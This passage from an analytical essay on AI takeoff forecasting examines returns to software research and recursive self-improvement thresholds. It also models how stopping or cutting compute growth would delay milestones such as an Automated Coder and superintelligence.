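Chan and his co-authors cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Averaging the three gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as it does today. If algorithms initially improve threefold a year, as in Epoch AI's older estimate, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the same acceleration takes about 29 months.

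Those estimates only weakly support such a large conclusion. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields include values below 1. The data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to research may have needed the extra chips. Chan and colleagues say this would make *r* too high. But *r* could also be too low, for example because most estimates leave out gains from post-training.

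Both camps draw on the same 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its estimate for OpenAI is the 0.95 above, with labour at about two-thirds of the research input. On fixed hardware only the labour part can grow, so the relevant return is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64. At that return, software progress slows down even once AI does all the research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress could already accelerate without more chips or people. Acceleration requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

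- **The return to research.** They set this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year.
- **The response of AI capabilities to better algorithms.** They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, which is 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm.
- **The response of research to AI capabilities.** Nobody has measured this directly, so they solve for the value it would need.

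The required value is 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, which is about 9% a point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

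That verdict is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay on software progress is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If so, the return to research becomes ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which Anthropic's survey result of 9% would pass. But a METR survey of technical workers found speed-ups of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that is 2% to 4% a point, below both thresholds.

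A shortage of chips could still limit a strong feedback loop. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for research compute. In its basic version the two are good substitutes, so plenty of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a version where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the two are almost perfect complements, and extra researchers achieve very little without extra chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether experiments have to be large as the crux of the debate. If the benefits of the most important advances appear only in large runs, researchers can't find those advances with small ones. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but nobody has shown how far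 such extrapolation works.

An appendix by Cunningham et al. considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stops growing, capabilities level off however good the algorithms become. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale gives some support to this assumption. But companies may have found algorithms that depend on scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. With a fixed compute budget, AI researchers might look for methods suited to small runs, as academic groups do now.

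*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a software explosion in which AI researchers improve the software while physical compute stays fixed. It doesn't help estimate how many years a compute slowdown adds, because by design it leaves out the compute for training and experiments, which is the part in dispute.

Recent evidence on how much coding agents can speed up AI research is mixed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it found them useful. In a METR test, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars a run, much sooner than returns to spending on human researchers.

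Software progress will most likely slow along with compute growth, but by less than the proportionality result implies, because AI already does some of the research. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) similarly predicts that limits on compute will slow horizon growth somewhat, that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss, and that substantial automation of AI research will begin once horizons reach tens of hours.

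### Ten times less compute

A 2026 analysis built on the AI Futures Model estimates the effect of a harsher slowdown, in which a company loses 90% of its R&D compute and stays at that level. In the median estimate, getting from one AI milestone to the next takes about six times as long as it would if the company's compute had merely stopped growing, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A takeoff that would have lasted one year with flat compute would last about six.

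The original model's formula for effective compute, accumulated training compute times current software efficiency, handles a sudden cut badly. Reducing the accumulated compute tenfold would make the company's best model worse overnight, although it still has the model. Leaving the accumulated compute alone and reducing only new training would let each new algorithm improve training runs from years ago at no cost. The analysis instead counts each operation at the software efficiency of the day on which the company performs it:

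yearly gain in effective compute = training operations a year × current software efficiency

When training operations fall tenfold, growth in effective compute falls tenfold too. It then recovers as software improves, until effective compute and software grow at the same rate. Software itself grows more slowly than before, because the company has fewer chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. In the long run the slowdown factor works out to

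*N* = (*ρ* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

where *ρ* is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort and *β* is defined as before. If *β* is close to zero, *N* equals *ρ*. If *β* is very large, *N* approaches the full factor of ten. METR's simpler timelines model offers a check. Its middle values are 0.65 for *β* and 0.69 for the exponent on compute, so a tenfold cut reduces research effort 4.9-fold and *N* comes to about 6.5.

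The simulated slowdown depends little on when the cut happens. At the median settings it stays between about 5 and 6, and it is about 5 if the cut comes two years before an Automated Coder. Most of the uncertainty comes from the present rate of software progress. The effect of experiment compute on research, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers, is also an important input.

The analysis makes several acknowledged simplifications. It assumes that the company cuts experiments, AI researchers and training by the same proportion, though it could protect whichever matters most. It also assumes that the elasticity of research effort to compute stays constant across the tenfold range. Finally, it treats all training as one continuous run, so the company never has to start a model from scratch. This last assumption favours the company with fewer chips, so the true slowdown is probably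 somewhat larger.

Cutting compute also slows algorithmic progress more when AI does the research, because automated researchers need chips to run. One rough estimate is that a fivefold cut would make progress about 2 times slower with human researchers and 3.5 times slower with fully automated ones.

### How far away is the threshold?

Even a complete stop in compute growth adds little delay if it comes shortly before the milestone. One of the AI Futures Model's builders ran the model with Kokotajlo's parameters and stopped the growth of training and experiment compute at two different dates.

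| Compute growth stops | Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never (default path) | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Stopping compute growth in 2029 adds about a year to the model's timeline, and stopping in 2027 adds nine. A company whose compute stops growing keeps the chips it has, so its research continues almost as before at first, then falls further behind as it goes without the chips it would have bought. The model's builder estimated that experiment compute supplies about 70% of the yearly growth in research effort. In the model, automated coding alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold. The run leaves out AI's help with chip design, so it probably makes the default takeoff too slow and understates the effect of a stop.

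The compute requirement matters so much in older forecasts for the same reason. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson personally estimated about a 50% chance that takeoff would last under three years, with a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP. With a median of 10³¹ FLOP, he raised that chance to 70%.

The next table covers different distances to the threshold and both sides of the dispute over software progress. It assumes that training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year for three more years, after which compute doubles every 20 months. In one column algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and in the other their growth slows in the same proportion as compute growth.

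| Effective compute still needed (orders of magnitude) | Years with no slowdown | Years if software keeps its pace | Years if software slows with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 18 |
| 12 | 10 | 16 | 31 |

A threshold three orders of magnitude away would be reached before compute growth slows, so the slowdown doesn't delay it. For a threshold twelve orders of magnitude away, the slowdown adds about 6 years if software progress keeps its pace and 21 if it doesn't. Crox's estimate for full automation, 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms, is about three orders of magnitude away if effective compute has kept growing 15-fold a year since late 2024. Cotra's evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, is about ten orders of magnitude away.
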